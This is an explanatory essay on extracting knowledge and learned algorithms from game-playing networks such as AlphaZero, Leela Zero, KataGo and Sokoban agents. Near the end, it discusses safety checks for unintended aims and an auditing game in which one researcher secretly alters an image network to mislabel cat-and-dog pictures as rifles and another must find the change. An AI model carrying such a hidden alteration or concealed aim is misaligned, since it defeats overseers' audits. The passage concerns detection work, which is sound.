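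Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. That may be partly right, since the network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess. But the probes kept most of their accuracy on Chess960, which is hard to explain if they were detecting only memorised openings. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the probes, which can learn shortcuts from standard positions even if the network's representation is general.

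Accuracy also fell with depth. Simple probes were right 70 to 85 percent of the time in layers 2 to 5, but only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18, not far above guessing. The team describes the later layers as "alien". The network may instead have combined the concepts into a judgement about the move, so that they still contribute to it but are no longer represented separately. Either way, a list of named concepts accounts for the early layers better than the late ones.

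### Looking for ideas without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that people didn't already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, often called a concept vector. To find positions likely to involve advanced knowledge, they first took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept the positions from its games in which the two preferred different moves.

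For each position they ran AlphaZero's search, took the line of play it chose, and compared it with inferior lines that it had explored. If some idea explains the choice, there may be a direction along which the network's activity is consistently higher in the chosen line. They therefore looked for a direction *v*, using as few of the network's internal values as possible, that satisfied

*v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ*

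at every step *t*, where *z⁺* is the activity in the chosen line and *z⁻* is the activity in an inferior one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose the activity is only three numbers, (4, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the inferior one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 4 for the first and 1 for the second, so it passes and uses only one number. In the layer where the team did much of its work, the activity is 16,384 numbers, and the direction has to pass against several inferior lines at once. The team also allowed the chosen line to have the lower value, since a plan may work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

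*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, tested the method on concepts with known labels. The inequalities held in 90 to 92 percent of new cases for a set of standard strategic themes, but in only 73 to 77 percent for terms from Stockfish's evaluation. When the team pushed the network's activity along a theme's direction, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the direction affects which move the network chooses.

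The search produced many directions, and most were useless for teaching. Some represented familiar ideas, and others worked in only one position. The team applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from an inferior one, and called these prototypes. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
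- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns of activity found in AlphaZero's own games, then from patterns found in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

Together the filters left fewer than 2% of the candidates. This figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is new or teachable, because the candidates were not a random sample of what it knows. The novelty filter is also indirect. It compares the network's activity on two collections of games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could look new.

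After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the early version matched the final network on new prototypes at a rate that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. So the prototypes of one direction seem to share something a learner can use.

### Four grandmasters learn from examples

The team then tested whether people could learn the same ideas. They recruited four top grandmasters: Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players tried to solve the puzzles. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched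 AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. Overall, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

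One puzzle shows what they had to learn. In the opening, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provokes a black pawn into advancing, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster picked. This seems to waste time, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. In one of the lines that follow, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance.

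Chess players have long known about provoking a weakness, but it is unusual to do it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The players received examples of each concept and AlphaZero's lines, without labels or explanations, and had to find the common idea themselves. Schut and colleagues say their method provides no written description. They tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, but warned that this might not capture it fully. The description would also fit many ordinary chess plans. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

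In terms of Filan's challenge, human players gained knowledge from the network without anyone stating it as propositions. They learned much as Stanley and Williamson's cyclist does, who learns from a demonstration that "this" is a way to ride. This also partly answers Ngo, since the players did pick up something from the network's trained instincts, though it became instinct for them too.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Only four players took part, and no group practised on AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts, so the grandmasters may simply have learned that strange-looking moves tended to be correct. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. Their test on an early version of AlphaZero did include this comparison, and the concept-specific examples clearly worked better. For the grandmasters, they report an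 average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The results for the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but even then the gain would be hard to attribute to chance.

One player failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. He found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a puzzle after the lesson he rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero often have the same ideas but prioritize them differently. If so, part of the missing knowledge may be how much weight to give familiar concepts, much as interstice suggested when he imagined his 20,000 coefficients.

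### Adding up the effects of stones

In 2023, Huilin Zhou and colleagues looked for such weights in a Go value network by extracting the interactions between stones. The underlying idea is to compare the network's output with different stones present. For two stones *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)*

Suppose the network gives Black a 40 percent chance of winning with neither stone *a* nor stone *b* on the board, 45 percent with only *a*, 42 percent with only *b*, and 60 percent with both. The stones add 5 and 2 points separately but 20 together, so their interaction adds 13 points. A person could record this as "these two stones support each other". The interaction among a larger set of stones is what remains of their combined effect after subtracting the effects of every smaller set inside it.

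The effects of all possible sets of stones add up exactly to the network's output. This is true of any function, so it doesn't show that the network's knowledge has a short description. Ten stones have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so the method gives a readable account only when a few sets contribute most of the total. Removing stones can also create positions that would never arise in a game, where the network's judgement may be unreliable. And an interaction found in one position doesn't show when the same shape will be valuable elsewhere, which a general proposition would have to include.

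### Motifs written as short programs

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) has come closest to extracting general propositions. Its method, BinProp, uses a language model to write motifs as short Python functions that take a position and return True or False. A simple example is "The player to move is ahead in material." Anyone who can read code can check what a motif means, and a computer can test it on any number of positions.

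The discovery stage uses 200,000 chess positions from strong players' online games. In half of them, Stockfish rates the player to move as ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half as behind by the same amount. The language model proposes a motif, and the program measures how often it appears in each half. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones.

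BinProp keeps a motif if its gap is more than 1 point and it isn't too similar to a motif BinProp already has. A motif is too similar if more than 70 percent of the winning positions that fit it also fit an existing motif. In that case, the new motif can replace the old one only if its gap is larger. The model receives the result and tries again, for 100 rounds.

Press and Golubev ran this with eight language models, which produced 192 motifs in total, from 11 for Kimi-K3 to 44 for GPT-5.5. Some are familiar, such as having both bishops when the opponent does not. A more unusual one, from Opus 5, detects enemy pieces stuck defending against passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Another, from GLM-5.2, counts material only in a block of 16 squares around the centre.

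The motifs follow the pattern that Allis found in Connect Four, with a few general rules and many narrow ones. Fable 5's strongest motif, which is mostly about material, has a gap of 56 points, the next strongest has a gap of 16, and half of its 20 motifs have gaps of about 2.5 points or less. Many of the narrow ones are also hard to hold in mind. All but one of the 20 combine several ideas, and some are long chains of alternatives and exceptions. The motifs are written in readable code, but at least a few probably fall outside Michie's human window.

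### How well the motifs generalise

To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp picks up to three motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. The test is whether these motifs still separate the two moves in positions the method was not given.

Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves to produce examples. For each position, the language model received four examples in which the advantage survived and four that followed the worse move. The test used eight new examples of each kind, plus eight near misses. A near miss begins with the best move and follows a good line until a weaker move loses the advantage.

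A motif should return True for the good positions and False for the bad positions and near misses. Its score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. If it is right about 7 of the 8 good positions, 6 of the 8 bad ones and 2 of the 8 near misses, it scores 2/8, or 0.25. This penalises superficial explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the examples the model was shown but is probably also true in the near misses.

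For comparison, the researchers asked each language model to write motifs for the position directly, without the discovery stage.

| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
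| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |

BinProp did better for every model in both games, although for DeepSeek in chess the improvement could be due to chance. Fable 5 improved most in chess, from 0.031 to 0.296. An older method, which uses probes of Leela Chess Zero (an open-source chess network) to guide written commentary, scored 0.051 with Fable 5 as the writer.

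The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they are low in absolute terms. A function that tossed a coin for every position would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three scores out of eight averages about 2.8 when each answer has an even chance of being right. Even the best chess and Go results are below this. Real motifs tend to give the same answer for similar positions, so they are often right or wrong about a whole group, and one bad group can reduce the score to zero. Since a coin toss explains nothing and still scores higher, a score of 0.296 can't mean that the motifs capture 30 percent of Stockfish's knowledge.

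The source of the improvement is also unclear. In tests with four of the models, choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the examples worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed motifs without seeing feedback or earlier motifs. Building a large stock of tested motifs seems to help, but the method of proposing and choosing them may matter less.

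### Would a chess master prefer them?

Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp with the directly written ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 percent, includes an even split. When two players answered the same question, they picked the same explanation only 63 percent of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, they preferred BinProp in 74.6 percent of choices, but there were only 71 of these, and the interval again includes an even split.

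Press and Golubev also used the motifs to build a small position evaluator, which is closer to what Filan wanted. They picked ten motifs at a time and fitted a weight to each, so that the weighted sum predicted Stockfish's evaluation. They then gave the evaluator pairs of positions, one reached through Stockfish's best move and one through a worse move, and checked whether it rated the first higher. Evaluators built from sets of motifs with better generalisation scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

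This evaluator has the form that interstice imagined, a weighted sum of features, but with ten readable features instead of 20,000 obscure ones. It is also very coarse, because ten true-or-false features allow at most 1,024 different evaluations for all the positions in chess. The correlation shows that motifs with higher scores carry more chess knowledge, but not how much of Stockfish's strength they could reproduce. The researchers neither tested the evaluator in games nor added the motifs to Stockfish's old hand-written function to see how much of the 250-point gap would close.

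### The same method in Go

For Go, Press and Golubev used 200,000 positions from games between players of at least 7 dan, evaluated by KataGo with an 18-block network. The player to move was 7.5 to 15 points ahead in half the positions and behind by a margin in the same range in the other half. The language models that wrote motifs directly often relied on exact locations, such as three black stones on one particular part of the board. BinProp found more general motifs. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties.

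These are sensible but fairly elementary Go concepts. Hand-written programs already counted liberties in the 1990s, and 13-kyu players know that a group with one liberty is in danger of capture. Nothing published so far suggests that the motifs include any of KataGo's knowledge that strong players lack.

The researchers also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37, for which the forum post had offered $50. They compared the move with three alternatives that KataGo rated highly, followed each for eight moves, and found three motifs that were true only after move 37. These motifs describe what changed on the board, which a win percentage does not, but they would probably not satisfy someone who wanted to know how a player could have thought of the move.

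BinProp also has a more basic limitation as an answer to Filan, because it doesn't examine the inside of the network. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well a motif separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A motif can therefore be true, useful and readable even if nothing in KataGo corresponds to it. BinProp selects motifs using KataGo's evaluations, so the motifs will reflect some of KataGo's errors, but only those that show up in the sampled positions. Large groups in closed rings are rare in expert games, so a motif about them would have little chance of passing the 1-point threshold.

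Schut and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their concepts come from inside AlphaZero but lack a description. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking language models to write motifs that predict activity along one of AlphaZero's internal directions. They could then check whether changing that activity affects the moves the motif implies.

### What players learned by themselves

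Go professionals began training with neural programs before researchers had extracted anything from them. The programs show good moves and winning chances but no reasons. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good. Because the study rated moves with the kind of program that players train with, it strictly shows only that professionals' decisions moved closer to such programs' evaluations. But the programs are so much stronger than the professionals that the professionals very probably also got better.

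Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured a change in one aspect of style, the number of unsettled areas a player keeps open at once. For each position, KataGo estimates who will own every point. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, see which estimates change, and repeat this many times. If the estimates for two groups tend to change together, the groups depend on each other. The strength of these links, adjusted for distance and other factors, gives a single number called tension, which is high when a move in one area is likely to affect several others.

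The level of tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Modern professionals' games are now close in tension to Leela Zero's. The players now move slightly closer to the previous move and make more contact with enemy stones. They did not reach this level of tension by copying obvious habits such as playing further from the previous move.

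AlphaGo is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the rise began about eight years before it beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the earlier rise coincided with the first programs that combined tree search with random games. But those programs were only as good as strong amateurs, so professionals probably had little to learn from them. Some of the increase may have come from changes among the players.

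Tension also doesn't measure skill. Random play produces the most tension for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters, because random players and beginners both leave weak groups all over the board. Professionals now seem able to leave more of the board unsettled without losing control of it, although they still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate. No one has written down how they decide which fights to postpone.

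## Reverse-engineering the learned algorithm instead

Press and Golubev's motifs can help a player see that a position is good, but they don't describe how KataGo works that out. Reverse engineering, which many researchers call mechanistic interpretability, means studying a network's weights and internal activity to work out its learned algorithm, the procedure that leads from the position to the output. Filan's safety motive was closer to this goal, but his challenge asked for the network's knowledge, and a person can have that knowledge without understanding the algorithm, or vice versa.

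### Short procedures and long tables

Minimax, the textbook method for playing a two-player game, assumes that each side will choose whatever is best for itself. Suppose move A allows replies that leave the first player with 3 or 5 points, and move B allows replies that leave her with 2 or 9. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2, so minimax plays A. Longer games only repeat this step, so anyone who follows the example understands the whole algorithm. But they still can't say what minimax would play on an empty Go board, because nobody could finish the calculation.

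Conversely, programs that use different algorithms can produce identical evaluations. For example, three programs could play Nim perfectly, one by looking up each position in a stored table, another by searching every continuation, and the third by applying Bouton's binary rule. All three would agree on who is winning in every position, so a complete list of their evaluations wouldn't show which program used which method.

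A small Go evaluator shows how unevenly a program can divide into algorithm and knowledge. It looks at every 3 by 3 square on the board, finds that square's pattern of black, white and empty points in a table, and adds up the values:

*score = 0*
*for each 3 by 3 square on the board:*
*add table[pattern in that square] to score*
*return score*

The procedure takes four lines. Each of the nine points can be in three states, so the table has 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, whose values would be set by training. Rotating or reflecting a pattern shouldn't change its value, which cuts the table to 2,862 entries. Any further reduction would have to come from regularities in the values.

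The four lines explain exactly how this program works, but not whether it assigns a high value to a ponnuki, the diamond of four stones. The ponnuki's entry gives that value but not its source, so someone who read only the entry might think it came from a search. Interstice's incompressibility argument is therefore a much bigger problem for full extraction than for reverse engineering, at least in a program like this one.

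The most ambitious kind of reverse engineering would also produce the table. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reports that Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, thought people might turn a network into code they could read, like running a compiler backwards. The code might be as big as the Linux operating system's kernel, but it would be faithful to the network.

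A reader, Wei Dai, asked whether "faithful" meant identical outputs. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, replied that rounding in computer arithmetic made this nearly impossible. He wanted a version that could replace the network without affecting its accuracy. It could round the weights and omit those that made no difference, but his team did not want a readable approximation. This standard is close to what Filan asked for in his new program, though he also wanted to know what the program believed.

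### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The most detailed attempt to reverse-engineer a Go network's learned algorithm concerns ladders, the staircase captures that can depend on a single distant stone. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied the largest Leela Zero network, which has 40 blocks of 256 channels and about 47 million weights. Leela Zero suited the study better than KataGo because its input contains only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, while KataGo's input already includes the outcome of ladders.

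Du made 50 pairs of positions. Each pair showed the same ladder with and without a ladder breaker, a stone of the defender's colour in the ladder's path. The network typically gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent without the breaker and 3.4 percent with it.

To find out which internal values caused this drop, Du used activation patching. This means running the network on the position without the breaker while replacing some of its internal values with those from the position that has one. If the move's probability falls as though the breaker were really there, those values carried the information. Du measured the effect as

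*(log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))*

which is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it accounts for the whole difference.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 percent, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The replacement changes only 1,805 numbers, one for each point of the board in each block. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 percent.

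Information can travel only two points per block in this network, and channel 118 registers the breaker almost as early as that limit allows. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and doesn't play them out internally. Some channels appeared to play the ladder out, but they had no effect on the network's judgement.

It is much less clear how channel 118 gets its values. Du traced them back to 154 layer-channel combinations, but these accounted for only 31.5 percent of the network's ladder reading, or about two fifths of channel 118's own effect. The channel also behaves almost identically when one stone is moved and there is no longer a ladder, so some other part of the network must recognise the ladder. Channel 118 handles only one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three seem to have similar channels.

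Du decided against mapping the full circuit, meaning every layer and channel that contributes and how they connect. Searching 10,240 combinations of layer and channel would have taken too much computation, and Du thought a huge diagram with no meaning attached would not be very interesting. Ladders are the opposite of the toy evaluator, because a Go teacher can state the relevant knowledge in a sentence (a defender's stone in the path usually lets the group escape), but the mechanism that applies it is spread over much of the network.

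Du also found a quirk in how the network evaluates passing, one that no Go teacher would have suggested. No point on the board corresponds to a pass, so the network stores this information along the top edge. The weights that read it also pick up a faint signal from the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that good moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass, and tested this on four rotated copies of an artificial position, which are equivalent in Go. The copy Du expected to stand out had a pass probability two to three times that of the others. Filan wanted challengers to predict how a program would respond to something new, and Du did this from the weights, without knowing what the network has learned about most of Go.

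### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Zero may not play out ladders internally, but a chess network seems to do something similar with combinations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero with search turned off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The paper used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so that a quick impression would rarely be enough to solve them.

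In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. For each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the network's internal values from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

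Patching the square of the third move, counting both players' moves, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that weren't involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the position. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50 to about 37 percent.

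Transformers move information between squares through attention heads. Each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square takes from every square. In one head in layer 12, a single attention weight often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a far larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. A probe trained on the network identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

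This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the researchers chose hard puzzles and kept only the ones the network solved. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. The effects are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues say they don't understand the exact algorithm well, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

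A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), suggests that the network does consider alternative lines. Cruz assembled 609 puzzles to study this and found that disrupting the squares used by one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh (the player's own fourth), although probes read that one poorly.

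However, the mechanism depends on where the pieces go. The head that Jenner's team found matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves somewhere else. If all three moves go to the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. If they go to three different squares, no head stands out. The network also uses some heads differently in positions that lead to checkmate. It may therefore look ahead using several partly separate mechanisms.

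### Finding the right move and not playing it

Even a full account of this look-ahead would not always predict the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the values after each layer of the same network directly into its final move-choosing stage, to see what it would play if it stopped there. These cut-off versions generally become stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 with no layers to 2,268 for the whole network. But in many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not.

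The researchers collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles, and look-ahead seemed to work normally in them. The squares of future moves still affected the output, and probes could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. In 97.0 percent of cases, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher, although its policy output chose another move. A list of this network's beliefs would therefore have to include both the value output's higher rating for the sacrifice and the policy output's choice of a different move.

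The rejected moves are usually aggressive, and the network usually plays quiet ones instead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice. The later layers put increasing weight on keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When the team altered the activity in layer 13 to reduce the weight on those threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the push may also have made the network play more aggressively in general, which helps because so many puzzles have aggressive solutions. In a separate sample of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the push also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Its overall solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it failed 129 puzzles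 that it had previously solved.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets, 93.1 percent of its tries went to the correct move. They think positions like these almost never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

Someone who had discovered only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. To predict the right one, she would also have needed to know how much weight the network gives to safety relative to a winning combination. Such weights are much like the entries in the toy evaluator's table.

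### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

Researchers have gone furthest with Sokoban, a much simpler game in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search or model of the rules. Each network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and some of their activity carries over to the next move.

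Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network more time to calculate.

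Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the network's activity to make it take the long one. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts for the player's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 percent for a box's route. Random directions worked in 4 to 34 percent. Based on how the plans developed, they thought the network was searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, but they did not show how its weights did this.

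Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the answer in the weights. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold the plan. For example, strong activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. Another 8 pick out the next move and 8 mark targets, boxes or the player. The procedure is roughly this:

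1. Some weights detect boxes and targets, and start short pieces of a route next to them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner.
3. A wall produces negative activity. The same weights pass it back along the route and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

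The researchers tested their labels by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous move. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen plan channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3 percent. The researchers also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4 and put a small replacement in for the network's last stage, which only accepted the original board size. The network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, could then solve a level on a 40 by 40 board.

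The network tends to take short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan channels don't record a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. The researchers used this timing effect to make the network choose the longer of two routes. A list of the network's beliefs might well include "the shorter route is better", which would usually predict its choice, but the network doesn't seem to store that judgement.

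These results come closer than any others here to a complete description of a learned algorithm, and the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained separately. But 21 of the 96 channels still have no label, and the researchers describe their work as partial. Sokoban is also an easier case than Go. It has few rules and each level is a new puzzle, so a good planning procedure provides most of what a player needs. A Go network must also learn the value of thousands of shapes.

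### When the algorithm is itself a long list

A network doesn't have to learn a simple procedure even when one exists. In Othello, a player who places a disc captures any straight row of enemy discs between it and another of their own. The usual code for this takes a few lines. It scans outward from the new disc in each of eight directions, passing over enemy discs, and if it reaches a friendly disc, it flips the ones in between.

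In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves learns to keep track of the board. The following year, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others looked at how it does so and found many local rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played on a particular square and certain discs lie next to it, a particular disc changes colour.

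On an 8 by 8 board, there are 1,036 ways to choose a new disc and a friendly disc that could trap a row between them, so a program with a separate rule for each would need 1,036 rules to do what one short loop does. The network's rules may not match these one for one, but the count gives an idea of how long a list of local rules can get even for a simple operation.

If Go networks work like this, the two goals become harder to tell apart, because writing out the learned algorithm would mean writing out a long list of conditions and results, much like the patterns in Fotland's program. Du's separate ladder channels for each diagonal direction slightly support this view. So do Cruz's results, in which the heads involved vary with the squares the moves go to. The Sokoban network is a counterexample, since it reuses the same few weights all over the board.

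Small size does not guarantee a readable algorithm either. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that carry out simple tasks. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and reports the position of the second largest. It has 16 internal values and 432 weights:

*16 × 16 + 16 + 16 × 10 = 432*

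A programmer could do the same job in a few lines of code. The Center's researchers explained versions with 10 and 32 weights well, but only partly understood the 432-weight network. Du's Leela Zero network has more than 100,000 times as many weights. The Center also sets a demanding standard for explanations, which must let a person calculate how often the network will be right without testing it on many examples. Even the Sokoban study is far from meeting that standard.

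### What each goal is useful for

Olah's most direct argument for extracting knowledge was his idea of microscope AI. People would train a network on data, look inside to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the network act. evhub's account uses the example of Google Translate. An ordinary user asks it for translations, while a linguist using it as a microscope would see everything it has learned about language. Olah thought that such systems would probably lose out to AI agents that act on their own, and he placed more hope in other uses of interpretability.

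Go should be a good game for trying this. In a review of the post, Filan noted that Go players had already changed their views on corner openings by studying the moves and winning chances that programs displayed. But he knew of no new Go knowledge found by looking inside the networks. He didn't even know whether the networks had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, where researchers could check the answer. Husna and Müller later showed that KataGo makes mistakes in some of those endgames, but they looked at its moves rather than its weights. In chess, the grandmasters who studied concepts from inside AlphaZero did learn something, though nobody could put it into words.

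Using a network as a microscope requires extracting its knowledge, and the algorithm alone would be of little use to a player. Channel 118 is an interesting discovery about Leela Zero, but it teaches nothing about ladders beyond what beginners learn in their first week. Likewise, people who write planning programs would immediately recognise the four steps in the Sokoban network.

Safety checks, such as finding out whether a network is planning or pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend, may not require understanding most of what the network knows. Olah's team practised such checks with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters an image network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles. Another has to find the alteration by examining the network, without looking at its mistakes.

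The Sokoban study found a harmless difference of this kind. Training gave the network a small penalty for every step, but the values that guide its choice of route don't include that penalty, even though its behaviour alone would have suggested that they do.

Showing that a network plans is much easier than showing that it doesn't. Jenner's team needed only one kind of puzzle in which future moves clearly affected the output. Showing that a network never plans would require explaining all of it, including channels like the 21 without labels. Du found no sign of search in how Leela Zero reads ladders, but this doesn't exclude search in a capturing race or a ko fight. A safety check that has to rule something out may therefore need to explain the network's mechanism almost as completely as full extraction would explain its beliefs.

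### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Some critics of microscope AI think a complete explanation is impossible in principle. They argue that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it, and that the part nobody understands may be important. This objection is more convincing for the toy evaluator's table than for its four lines of code. But Sandmann's forgotten puzzles show that the unexplained part can change the result even after researchers have found something as striking as look-ahead.

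One alternative to understanding everything is to prove selected properties by machine. A model checker is a program that tries to prove a precise claim about a whole system, including parts no person can read. People would have to understand the claim and trust a separate program that verifies the proof, but they wouldn't need to follow the proof.

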